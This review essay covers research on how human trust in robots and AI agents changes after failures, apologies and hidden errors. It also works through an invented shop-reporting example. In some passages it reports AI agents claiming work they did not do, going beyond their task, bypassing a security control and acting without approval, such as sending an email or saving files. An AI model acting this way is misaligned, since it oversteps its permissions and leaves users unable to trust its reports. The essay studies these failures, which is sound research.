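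The comparison between the two starting levels has two weaknesses. Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the 70 per cent group separately, so its members may have differed from the others in ways that affected trust. The 70 per cent group also saw about 30 failures in total, compared with about 75 in the 50 per cent group, so the difference in trust could come from the number of failures rather than from a bad start.

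Telling participants after each trial whether the aid was right would help distinguish between the explanations. If trust then rose in the 50 per cent group, the lack of feedback had probably prevented recovery. If trust still fell, the early failures had probably done lasting damage. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how such feedback affects trust when an aid's reliability changes.

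### Apologies and explanations

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested a four-legged robot's apology with 30 students in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it reported how many bricks were left in a storage area. In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Before working with the robot, participants had an average trust of 65.3 on a scale from 0 to 100.

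| Time of rating | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, trust fell by 19.5 points after the failure and rose by 8.6 points after the apology, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. In the counting task, it recovered 38 per cent.

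The apology may not have caused all of this increase. Every participant received it, so there was no comparison group that rated their trust a second time without an apology. Some participants might have given a higher rating anyway once their annoyance had passed, or because they guessed that the researchers expected the apology to help.

In the fetching task, participants' questionnaire ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication fell to the mid-60s after the failure and returned to the high 70s after the apology. Their ratings of its competence and consistency fell from the 70s to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. The apology therefore improved participants' impression of the interaction more than their view of the robot's ability.

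Tabatabaei and colleagues provide better evidence about apologies because their experiment included failures with no apology. In it, 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a robot, taking turns to place the pieces. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up.

The robot responded differently to each participant's three failures:

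- It carried on as if nothing had happened.
- It apologised in case something had gone wrong, and asked the participant to fix any problem.
- It said what had gone wrong and apologised. If it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, it also corrected the error.

When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, participants trusted it significantly more if it gave either kind of apology than if it gave none. The fuller response had no significant advantage over the vague apology. When the robot froze, its response made no significant difference. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people may see a short pause as normal, so an apology could draw attention to a failure they would otherwise have tolerated.

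Participants rated their trust only after finishing the puzzle. The results therefore show that an apology can leave trust higher after a failure, but not how much trust people lost and then regained.

Other experiments, which Tabatabaei and colleagues summarise, suggest that a robot's response to its failure also affects trust. Karli and colleagues found that a promise to do better raised trust more than a simple explanation did. But Nesset and colleagues found that if a robot made a promise and then failed again, trust fell further than if it had not responded to the first failure. Lane and colleagues found that robots that corrected their mistakes without asking permission restored trust more effectively than robots that waited for approval or did nothing.

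Explaining possible failures in advance may also help. In Kraus and colleagues' second study, some drivers learned beforehand that reflections could interfere with the car's sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice. When the malfunction occurred in the main drive, their trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67, which was not statistically significant. Trust fell slightly more, from 5.73 to 5.61, among drivers who had the same preparation but no malfunction at that point.

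The explanation may have mattered more than the practice. All drivers in the first study had also experienced a malfunction during practice, but they did not learn what caused it. Those who experienced another in the main drive still lost trust. This is only indirect evidence, because it compares participants from two studies.

### Repeated failures

Trust may recover less well after a second failure than after the first. In the first study by Kraus and colleagues, the car asked drivers to take over when it reached the limits of what it could do. Trust fell after the first request and recovered as the automated drive continued. After a second request, trust fell from 5.72 to 5.12 among drivers who had not experienced a malfunction, then to 5.02 after more automated driving. It also kept falling among drivers who had experienced one. Drivers gave no later ratings, so the study does not show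 how long the loss lasted.

Repeated failures can also reduce people's willingness to delegate. In the construction-robot experiment, 90 per cent of participants would have given the robot another chance at a similar task after one failure, but only 63 per cent would have after two. Average trust at the end of the two tasks differed by only about 4 points, at 65.2 and 61.0. A small difference in trust can therefore accompany a much larger difference in willingness to rely on a system. This would happen if many users were close to the point at which they stop using it. Participants who would not continue commonly said that two errors in two simple tasks made the robot seem unreliable.

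Esterwood and Robert have studied repeated violations of trust by robots and attempts to restore that trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues summarize this work as suggesting that repeated failures may gradually erode trust, and that people usually regain only part of it when failures disrupt the task or endanger safety.

Tabatabaei and colleagues did not find this gradual decline in their own experiment. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, but did not change significantly after the second or third. Nesset and colleagues also found that the first failure lowered trust most.

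The tangram experiment could not show whether trust recovered between failures, because participants did not rate their trust after the third and fifth puzzles, which contained no failures. Trust may have stayed low from the first failure onwards, or it may have recovered between failures and fallen again after each one.

That experiment was designed mainly to compare repeated failures of the same kind with failures of different kinds. Eighteen people saw the same kind of failure three times, and 36 saw three different kinds. If a robot keeps failing to pick up pieces, the user may blame the gripper and learn what to expect. If it freezes, then misplaces a piece, then fails to pick one up, the user may think the whole robot is unreliable.

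After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds of failure rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen the same kind twice, but this difference had disappeared after the third. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Tabatabaei and colleagues write in their abstract that failures of the same kind also reduced trust less than failures of different kinds. The average ratings point that way, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

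The severity of the previous failure had a clearer effect. Participants gave lower trust ratings after a failure when the previous one had been mild than when it had been severe. Tabatabaei and colleagues think people who have just seen a severe failure may expect less of the robot, so another failure surprises them less.

### Why the results differ

The experiments on recovery through later successes differ in several ways that could explain their results.

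| Experiment | Failures | Could users tell when the system succeeded? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violette and colleagues | 1 | Yes | Complete after at most two successes |
| Kraus and colleagues, malfunctions | 1 | Yes | Complete after one or two more manoeuvres |
| Manchon and colleagues, early failure | 1 | Yes | Partial |
| Manzey and colleagues, early failure | 1 | Yes, by checking | About 20 successes needed |
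| Rittenberg and colleagues, 50 per cent at first | About 75 | Not reliably | None |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, 70 per cent at first | About 30 | Not reliably | Trust grew |

The number of failures explains part of the pattern. Trust recovered fastest in two of the experiments with one failure, and did not recover in the experiment with the most failures. But trust recovered slowly or only partly after a single failure in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues and by Manchon and colleagues.

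A long record of failures can also keep a user's estimate of reliability too low, even if the user knows the result of every trial. The aid that began at 50 per cent was right on about 225 of its 300 trials. Someone who assumed that its reliability never changed would estimate it at 75 per cent at the end, when it was perfect. To estimate it more accurately, the user would have to realise that the early trials no longer reflected the aid's reliability.

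Measuring trust with bets could make recovery look more complete than it is. People should bet on a robot instead of a coin whether they think its chance of success is 60 per cent or 95 per cent, so only their confidence ratings would distinguish them. But Kraus and colleagues found fast recovery with ordinary trust questionnaires, so the use of bets cannot be the main reason for the different results.

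Whether users can tell that the system is succeeding seems more important. Strickland (2024) describes people learning how reliable an aid is by seeing each time whether its decision was correct. The people who bet on the robot could watch the bottle land in the bin, and the drivers could see the car overtake safely. The people who judged colours had much less evidence of whether the system was right.

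People may misinterpret a system's results even when they can see them. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study, found that people's observations of changes in a robot's reliability differed from what the outcome probabilities would predict. One user may therefore quickly regain trust after a run of successes that another dismisses as luck.

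## What users learn when they see only an AI agent's results

People who delegate a multi-step task to an AI agent usually see only the finished work. Unlike most participants in experiments, they have to judge its quality on their own. Their trust then depends on how good the work seems, which can differ from its actual quality.

### A task of twenty steps

Suppose the manager of a small shop has an agent prepare a sales report every working day. The numbers in this example are invented. Each report takes 20 steps, such as opening a file or adding up a column, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of a mistake, called a step error. The agent corrects 90 per cent of its step errors before it finishes. Any remaining error causes an outcome failure, meaning a wrong or missing report. The manager detects half of these failures, called noticed failures, and counts every other report as a success.

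The chance that all 20 steps go right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent, so 64 per cent of runs contain a step error. The chance that a step leaves an uncorrected error is 5 per cent times 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. Over 20 steps, the outcome fails in 9.5 per cent of runs, and the manager notices a failure in 4.8 per cent of runs.

| What happens | Reports out of 1,000 | How the report looks to the manager |
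|---|---|---|
| No step error | 358 | Good |
| Step errors, all corrected | 546 | Good |
| Outcome failure, not noticed | 48 | Good |
| Outcome failure, noticed | 48 | Wrong or missing |

Of every 1,000 reports, 952 look good to the manager, but about 5 per cent of those are wrong. The agent therefore appears 95.2 per cent reliable to her, although its actual reliability is 90.5 per cent.

If she watched the agent work, she would see mistakes in nearly two runs out of three, and she might also lose trust over steps that were not mistakes. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people followed a robot through a virtual military mission to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. In training, the robot took the planned route over a bridge. In the actual mission, it left that route because the river had dried up, which participants could not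 yet see. It explained this to only half of them.

Right after the robot turned, people who had received no explanation rated its trustworthiness 1.2 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who had received one. Participants in both groups then learned either that the team had arrived two minutes early or that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. Final ratings were 1.6 points higher after success than after failure. This difference was about the same whether or not the robot had explained the turn, and a good outcome restored much of the trust lost when it gave no explanation.

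Users who see only results therefore avoid one kind of unnecessary loss of trust, but they can judge the agent only by the result. The experiment is an imperfect model of delegation. Most participants were students, each saw only one unexpected turn, and the robot that gave no explanation did not speak at all, so some of the difference may come from hearing a voice. A message on the screen also told everyone how the mission had ended, whereas the shop manager has to work that out for herself.

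### Longer tasks

The percentages in the example depend on several assumptions:

- every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened in earlier steps;
- the agent is equally likely to correct any error;
- one uncorrected error is enough to ruin the result;
- the manager is equally likely to notice any outcome failure, whatever her experience with the agent;
- a failure on one day does not make a failure on another day more or less likely.

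If all of them hold, longer tasks fail more often, and fewer users have a run of good results.

| Steps | Runs with a step error | Outcome failures | Noticed failures | Users who notice no failure in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 61% |
| 40 | 87% | 18% | 9.1% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 20% | 11% |

The agent fails more often than it succeeds on tasks of 139 steps or more. That threshold is much lower if a few more errors go uncorrected. According to the calculation in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step is more likely to fail than succeed after 69 steps.

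Measured agents can be far less reliable than the invented one. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) uses an average reliability of 61 per cent per step to project success rates of 42 per cent for 8-step tasks, 33 per cent for 20-step tasks and 24 per cent for 100-step tasks. A single agent with that reliability would complete an 8-step task only 2 per cent of the time, so the projections probably average over very different agents or tasks rather than describe any one agent.

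Whether agents have a constant chance of failing at each step is disputed. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord called the evidence only suggestive. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), he later concluded that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on.

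Zhao shows that the usual data cannot establish whether AI agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task. The data come from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. METR compares agents' success rates with the time a human needs for each task, and the rates fall more and more slowly as tasks get longer. This could mean that agents become less likely to fail the further they get, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant chance of failure, produces the same curve. A chance of failure that rises within each task can also produce it.

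Running the same task several times gives more information. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, calculated that in 83 per cent of such sets of runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60 per cent. An agent that fails a task once is therefore likely to fail the same task again.

This matters because many users delegate the same kind of task repeatedly. Suppose half of the agent's users have easy tasks and notice a failure in 1 per cent of them, while the other half have harder tasks and notice a failure in 8.5 per cent. The average is still about 4.8 per cent, but 66 per cent of users notice no failure in ten tasks, compared with 61 per cent if every user had the average rate. An early failure is also more informative, because 88 per cent of the users who notice one within their first four tasks have the harder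 tasks.

### How many errors agents correct

The agent in the example corrects 90 per cent of its step errors, which is optimistic. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 records of agents that browsed websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, or moved between several programs. Two language models marked each error and whether the agent later corrected it without help, and three researchers checked every mark.

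The records contain 1,403 errors, or 1.1 per run, close to the average of one per run in the example. Agents corrected 55 per cent of their errors in desktop tasks and 33 per cent in web tasks. Each correction typically took two or three steps. In desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66 per cent of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46 per cent, so the share may be higher for newer models.

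The example's predictions are very sensitive to the share of errors the agent corrects. If the shop's agent corrected only 55 per cent of its errors, 37 per cent of reports would be wrong or missing instead of 9.5 per cent. The manager would notice a failure in 18 per cent of runs, and only 13 per cent of users would complete ten tasks without noticing one.

Errors and results are also less closely related than the example assumes. Agents that corrected all of their marked errors completed the task 60 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those that corrected none. Correcting only some was no better than correcting none, at 18 per cent. Some uncorrected errors are therefore harmless, and some tasks fail even when the agent corrects every marked error.

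Some errors are also harder to correct than others. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared cases in which a software tool returned an error message with cases in which it returned a wrong result and no message. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91 per cent of trials with a message and about 59 per cent of those without one. They also reported a problem in 27 per cent of trials in which nothing had gone wrong, so some of the 59 per cent may reflect general caution.

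Suppose half of step errors were loud and half were quiet, such as a wrong but plausible number copied into the next step. If an agent corrected every error it detected, about 83 per cent of the remaining errors would be quiet. Users probably also find quiet errors the hardest to see. An agent that gets better at correcting obvious mistakes may therefore leave its users with fewer failures but a larger share that they do not notice.

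Errors can also lead to further errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that a programming agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded in editing code 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent of the time after a failed edit. This difference may exist partly because edits fail more often in difficult tasks. If mistakes do cluster within runs, the same number of mistakes leads to fewer faulty reports, because several fall in the same one.

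### How many failures users notice

No study gives a general figure for the share of outcome failures that users notice, and the one half in the example is only a guess. But experiments show that users miss many. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people used agents that operate a computer and reviewed the work before accepting it. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got one of nine attempts wrong in one task, five of ten in another and ten of twelve in a third. Many participants looked mainly at the final result rather than the record of steps, or checked only when something seemed unlikely.

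Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, visibly defective so that it failed a set of hidden checks, or silently defective so that it passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects because they ran general checks that could not have revealed them, yet they felt highly confident.

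Before this experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked the system's work at first, but added, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started verifying answers again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. If this is typical, users become less likely to notice failures as their trust rises, contrary to the assumption in the example. A user whose first results happened to be good would then keep missing failures and have even less reason to check for them.

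Showing users more of the agent's work may not solve this. In a simulation of air traffic control, 192 people worked with automation that failed only once. Some had automation that resolved conflicts between aircraft, and some also had a display that highlighted the conflicts. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people with a correct display noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people without one, and the share who missed it was 8 percentage points lower. But when the display also failed to highlight the conflict, the share who missed the failure was 15 percentage points higher than among people without a display.

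The manager might likewise find a wrong total more easily if the agent showed her the sales figures it had used. But if it had copied those figures wrongly, they would match the wrong total and might reassure her. The controllers' case is only an analogy, since they had to react quickly and she can take as long as she likes.

### Trust in an agent with hidden failures

After ten reports, 61 per cent of managers in the same position have noticed no failure, but only 37 per cent have received no wrong reports. Another 24 or 25 per cent have received at least one wrong report without noticing, and their trust rises just as much as if every report had been right.

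The table shows how trust would change under the three updating rules. The starting trust of 0.80 and the effects of successes and failures are the same as in the ten-task example. Users stop once trust falls below 0.60.

| | Fixed rate | Beta model | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after ten tasks without a noticed failure | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Tasks on which a first noticed failure ends use | 1 to 4 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
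| Users who stop for this reason | 18% | 9% | 5% |
| Successes needed to regain trust after a noticed failure on task 10 | 15 | 39 | 41 |

Under every rule, a user who misses a failure trusts the agent more than if they had noticed it. Whether that trust is too high depends on the rule. If trust is read as an estimate of reliability, 0.93 is too high for an agent that succeeds 90.5 per cent of the time, and 0.85 is too low. The falling-rate user's trust stays below the agent's true success rate because later successes barely raise it.

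Every rule also implies that an agent's corrected errors don't affect the trust of someone who sees only results. Two agents with the same failures in their results would earn the same trust, even if one made ten times as many mistakes along the way and corrected them all.

Experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) support the idea that failures lower reliance only if people find out about them. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that tried to persuade them of a particular answer. For each participant, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In one experiment, with 420 participants, the assistant used the last conversation to argue for the wrong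 answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence.

Among participants who had seen the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 67 per cent, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 per cent. Among those who had not, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 38 per cent and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 48 per cent, but the difference was not significant. An earlier experiment also withheld the correct answers, and it ended with a question that participants felt unsure about. The assistant persuaded about 90 per cent of them regardless of its record.

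Participants who were not shown the correct answers sometimes resisted false advice on questions they felt sure about, but they did not rely on the assistant any less afterwards. Suspecting an error may not be enough to lower reliance. If so, the manager's trust might fall only when she checks a figure and finds it wrong, not when it merely looks odd to her.

Jones and colleagues also found that reliance was high from the first conversation and mostly fell after that, which fits the high starting trust in the example. The experiments also differ from delegation in that the assistant gave advice but did no work, it argued for wrong answers when instructed to, and participants had only five conversations with it.

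### Users who stop by chance

Under fixed-rate updating, 18 per cent of users stop within four tasks, even though they have the same agent as everyone else. Because of the hot stove effect, they never find out that they were unlucky: once they stop using the agent, they don't see the later results that could correct their view of it.

Under the other two rules, fewer users stop, but chance still determines which ones. This is true of any rule with a stopping threshold that one early failure is enough to cross. The number of users who stop depends on the rule, but chance alone determines who they are only if everyone's tasks are equally hard. If tasks differ as much as in the earlier calculation, most users who stop are right to think that the agent does worse than average on their work.

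Careful users should also be more likely than careless ones to stop using an agent. Under fixed-rate updating, the manager's chance of stopping within four tasks would be 33 per cent instead of 18 if she noticed every outcome failure. People who check an agent's work poorly would therefore be overrepresented among those still using it after a few months. This prediction also holds under the other two rules. Researchers could test it by measuring how well new users detect planted errors and recording who still uses the agent later.

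### How long recovery takes

If a user updates trust at a fixed rate and notices a first failure on the tenth task, trust falls from 0.92 to 0.65 and takes 15 successes to return to 0.92. That recovery takes five minutes in a laboratory with a trial every 20 seconds, but three weeks for the shop manager, who gets five reports a week. Under the Beta model, the manager's recovery would take nearly eight weeks.

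Infrequent use delays recovery under every rule, but the number of successes needed differs between rules. That number can also be misleading. The falling-rate user needs 41 successes to recover fully but has lost less than 3 points of trust out of 100, so hardly anyone would notice that trust had not fully returned.

With a 4.8 per cent chance of noticing a failure on each task, about 52 per cent of users would notice another failure within the next 15 tasks, and so would not get 15 good results in a row. If trust updates at a fixed rate, about 36 per cent would stop using the agent, because a second failure on any of the first nine tasks takes trust below 0.60. In a typical experiment on recovery, the researcher ensures that only successes follow the failure, whereas an agent's users may see more failures.

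### Failures that users notice late

The manager may notice a failure at once or never, as in the cases so far, but she might also find out weeks later, for example when her accountant compares the reports with the bank statements. The day the failure happened then differs from the day she learned of it. In laboratory experiments with immediate feedback, the two are the same.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents with AI systems, describes a firm that published the result of a chain of tools based on GPT-4o. An academic outside the firm then found the errors. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice often comes late as well. It may also be hard to interpret, since a business decision can fail for many reasons besides bad advice.

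With a delay, a user may notice an early failure late. Suppose the agent fails on the first of ten tasks and succeeds on the other nine. The table compares each user's trust after the tenth task in two cases, one where the user notices the failure immediately and one where the user learns of it only after the tenth task. The comparison assumes that no user stops using the agent. When the Beta user learns of the failure, they take back the success wrongly credited to the first task, while the others react to the news when it arrives.

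| Rule | Noticed at once | Noticed after task 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Beta model | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Falling rate | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Under the fixed-rate and falling-rate rules, a failure's effect on final trust depends on the day the user learns of it. An early failure that the user discovers late has almost the same effect as a late failure. Under the Beta model, neither the day of the failure nor the day the user learns of it affects final trust. Studies of real users that record only when a failure happened could therefore find no effect of timing, or an incorrect one.

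If users stop using the agent when their trust falls too low, learning of a failure late can also keep them using it. When the fixed-rate user notices the first task's failure at once, trust drops to 0.56 and the user stops. When the user learns of it after ten tasks, trust has had time to rise, so it drops only to 0.65 and the user continues. Some of that trust came from counting a wrong result as a success.

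A late discovery should also make users doubt other results that seemed good, because it shows that they can miss failures. Suppose the manager knows that 9.5 per cent of reports fail, and thinks she is equally likely to be someone who notices nine failures in ten or someone who notices only half. A report that looks good to her has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong if she notices nine in ten, and a 5 per cent chance if she notices half. If one such report turns out to be wrong, the probability that she notices only half rises from 50 to 83 per cent. Among 50 other reports that looked good, she should now expect about 2.2 to be wrong instead of 1.5.

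That is a modest increase, but it assumes that failures are independent. The agreement between repeated runs in METR's data suggests that they often are not. If the agent left returned goods out of one report, it may have left them out of every report.

None of the three rules includes this inference, since each treats the discovery as a single failure. But one discovery can lead to others if it prompts the manager to check her old reports. Under the Beta model, one wrong report among the first ten leaves her trust at 0.76. If she finds two more, it falls to 0.52 and she stops using the agent, even though it made no new errors that day.

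## How people who use AI agents respond to failures

Studies of people who use AI agents support some of the predictions for users who see only results, but none tests whether an early outcome failure harms trust more than a late one. Experienced users often keep delegating after a failure but change how they instruct or check the agent. However, surveys of these users leave out anyone who stopped using agents after a bad start.

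### Experienced users who go on delegating

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology, used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 types of delegation failure. They use the term for cases where an agent handles a task in a way its user did not expect, such as reporting work it has not done, going beyond the task, or continuing to run without making progress.

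They then surveyed 73 people, most of whom delegated tasks to agents very often. Each person read scenarios about five types of failure, which produced 365 sets of ratings. For each type, participants said whether they had experienced it and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again.

In 187 of the 365 cases, the participant had experienced the failure. These participants rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who found it plausible but had never experienced it, and they were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants and between types of failure.

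This result can be consistent with the experiments in which trust falls after a failure, because Mittal and colleagues asked each person only once. They compared different people and did not measure how any one person's willingness changed after a failure. Someone whose willingness fell from 5 to 4 after a failure would still be more willing than someone who only imagined a failure and answered 3.

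Participants also described how they would work differently in the long term. The most common measure they proposed, at 36 per cent of the total, was changing the instructions they gave the agent. They also proposed checking the agent's work by hand and restricting what it could do without asking. One participant, whose agent had changed code outside the task, discarded the changes and redid the work. This participant now reviews every change instead of trusting the agent's summary, but rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

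The three updating rules leave out such responses, because users who follow the rules either carry on as before or stop using the agent. Better instructions could make later failures rarer and so help trust recover. Closer checking could lower trust at first. If the shop manager in the 20-step example began to notice nine in ten outcome failures instead of half, she would find a problem in 8.6 per cent of reports instead of 4.8 per cent. Her trust might then fall even though the agent was as reliable as before.

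The study provides only indirect evidence about outcome failures. Mittal and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent was simply unable to do the task, such as solving a coding problem. An agent can also ignore its instructions and still produce a good result.

### Severe failures that are hard to notice

Across the 23 types of failure, participants expected the more severe ones to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). One example is an agent that bypasses a security control to finish its task. These are opinions about how noticeable a failure would be, not measurements of how many people noticed it. People may consider a failure more serious because it is hard to notice.

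If the opinions are right, users learn mainly from minor failures. Suppose half of the shop agent's outcome failures are minor and half are severe, and the manager notices 80 per cent of the minor ones but only 20 per cent of the severe ones. She notices half of all failures, but only one in five of the failures she notices is severe. Her trust may roughly match how often she sees the agent fail, but she will underestimate how serious its failures are.

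This could also help explain why people who had experienced a type of failure thought it less serious. Participants could report only the failures they had noticed, and these may have been mostly the mild cases of each type. Some people who said they had never experienced a type of failure may have done so without noticing.

Before seeing any scenarios, survey participants had to describe one failure they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure. The types they mentioned most often were not the ones participants later reported experiencing most often. For example, 81 per cent of the people asked about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it earlier. Because participants had to give only one example, this shows which failures came to mind first, not how many they had forgotten. Which failures come to mind still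 matters for end-of-run trust, because it relies on memory.

### People who have already stopped

Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users because they needed people who could judge the failures. Participants averaged 4.73 on a five-point scale of how often they used agents. Such a sample would not include people who gave up on agents after an early failure, which is the behavior the hot stove effect describes.

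The shop agent example shows how much this could distort a survey. If users update their trust at a fixed rate and stop once it falls below 0.60, about 80 per cent of them would still be using the agent after ten tasks. Of those still using it, 23 per cent would have noticed a failure, compared with 39 per cent of everyone who started. A researcher who surveyed only current users would conclude that people tolerate failures well, and would find nobody who had noticed one on the first four tasks.

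Selection alone could also make experienced users seem more willing to delegate. Suppose 100 people imagine a failure and then rate their willingness to delegate. Half answer 4 and half answer 2, for an average of 3. Another 100 people experience the failure and would give the same ratings, but 30 of those who would have answered 2 stop using agents. The average among the remaining 70 is 3.43. That gap of 0.43 is about half as large as the one Mittal and colleagues found.

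These figures are invented, and experiencing a failure may actually make later ones less alarming. Users who know how to undo an agent's mistakes have less reason to fear another one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow people from their first task and keep surveying those who stop using the agent.

### Automatic approval and interruption

Data from the coding agent Claude Code show what users actually do. By default, the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can let it act without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reported how this choice changes as users gain experience.

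New users approve every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder, and the share rises to over 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the agent's work in response to one message), compared with 5 per cent among new users.

Growing trust, the explanation given in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, is only one possible reason for the change. Anthropic notes in the study, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that users may simply be adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. Users can also tire of approving actions. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

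More frequent interruptions do not necessarily mean less trust either. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, while a user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Automatic approval and interruptions could therefore both become more common because users stop checking each step in advance and watch for problems instead. Automatic approval makes users more like the shop manager, who sees only results, but those who interrupt the agent are still following at least some of its work.

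Selection affects these figures too. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged more than four a day. The share of automatic approval could double without any user changing their behaviour. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always approve automatically and the other 80 never do so. If all 20 stayed but only 30 of the others did, the share would rise from 20 to 40 per cent.

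A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages fewer than two sessions per person, which is too few to follow most people through a failure and what comes after it. Neither set of figures shows what users do after an outcome failure.

### First use and a longer project

Studies that assign people a tool are less affected by this selection problem. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot, which writes and explains code. The students first attended an 80-minute lecture with demonstrations and a short exercise, then had ten days to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines with Copilot's help. After each stage, they said whether their trust had changed.

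| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Decreases in trust were more common after the project, but increases still slightly outnumbered them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average response to "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project. Neither rise was statistically significant.

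The students' trust showed little sign of having settled after first use. About 76 per cent reported a change after the project, compared with 66 per cent after the lecture. But the two stages are hard to compare. The project was much longer and more difficult, so Copilot may have failed more often, and students had more chances to notice.

Early errors did not necessarily lower trust. The instructor deliberately showed students some of Copilot's mistakes, and 26 per cent of those whose trust rose after the lecture mentioned incorrect code when they explained why. But after the project, incorrect code was one of the two most common reasons for a fall in trust, along with the need for a competent programmer to do the parts of the work that Copilot could not. Students have to find and fix the errors in a project, but not those in a demonstration.

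Shah and colleagues did not control when Copilot made errors, so their results do not show whether early errors damage trust more than later ones. The students also worked on the code themselves and could test it, unlike someone who delegates a whole task and sees only the result. Because the project required Copilot, the study could not measure how many students would have stopped using it if given the choice.

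### Regret after a good result

A user may also dislike what an agent did even if the result is good. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. All had used chatbots but had little experience delegating to agents. Each student completed five tasks in a 45-minute session and rated each task from 1 to 5.

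| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was lowest for the email, which the agent sent without first showing it to the student. All 20 students raised this concern, including one who had told the agent to send the email once it was written. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases like this, where users accept that the agent did the work well but regret that it acted without their approval.

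Trust may depend on how an agent does a task as well as on whether it succeeds. In the email case, the agent produced what the student had asked for, but the way it did so may have lowered trust. The shop manager's case leaves this out, because each task is either a success or a failure and a success always raises trust. Even users who see only results can later discover what the agent did to get them. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

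The missing approval step may not be the only reason for the lower trust, because students also rated the email as less successful than any other task. The email also went to another person and could not be unsent, whereas students could check the files before submitting them.

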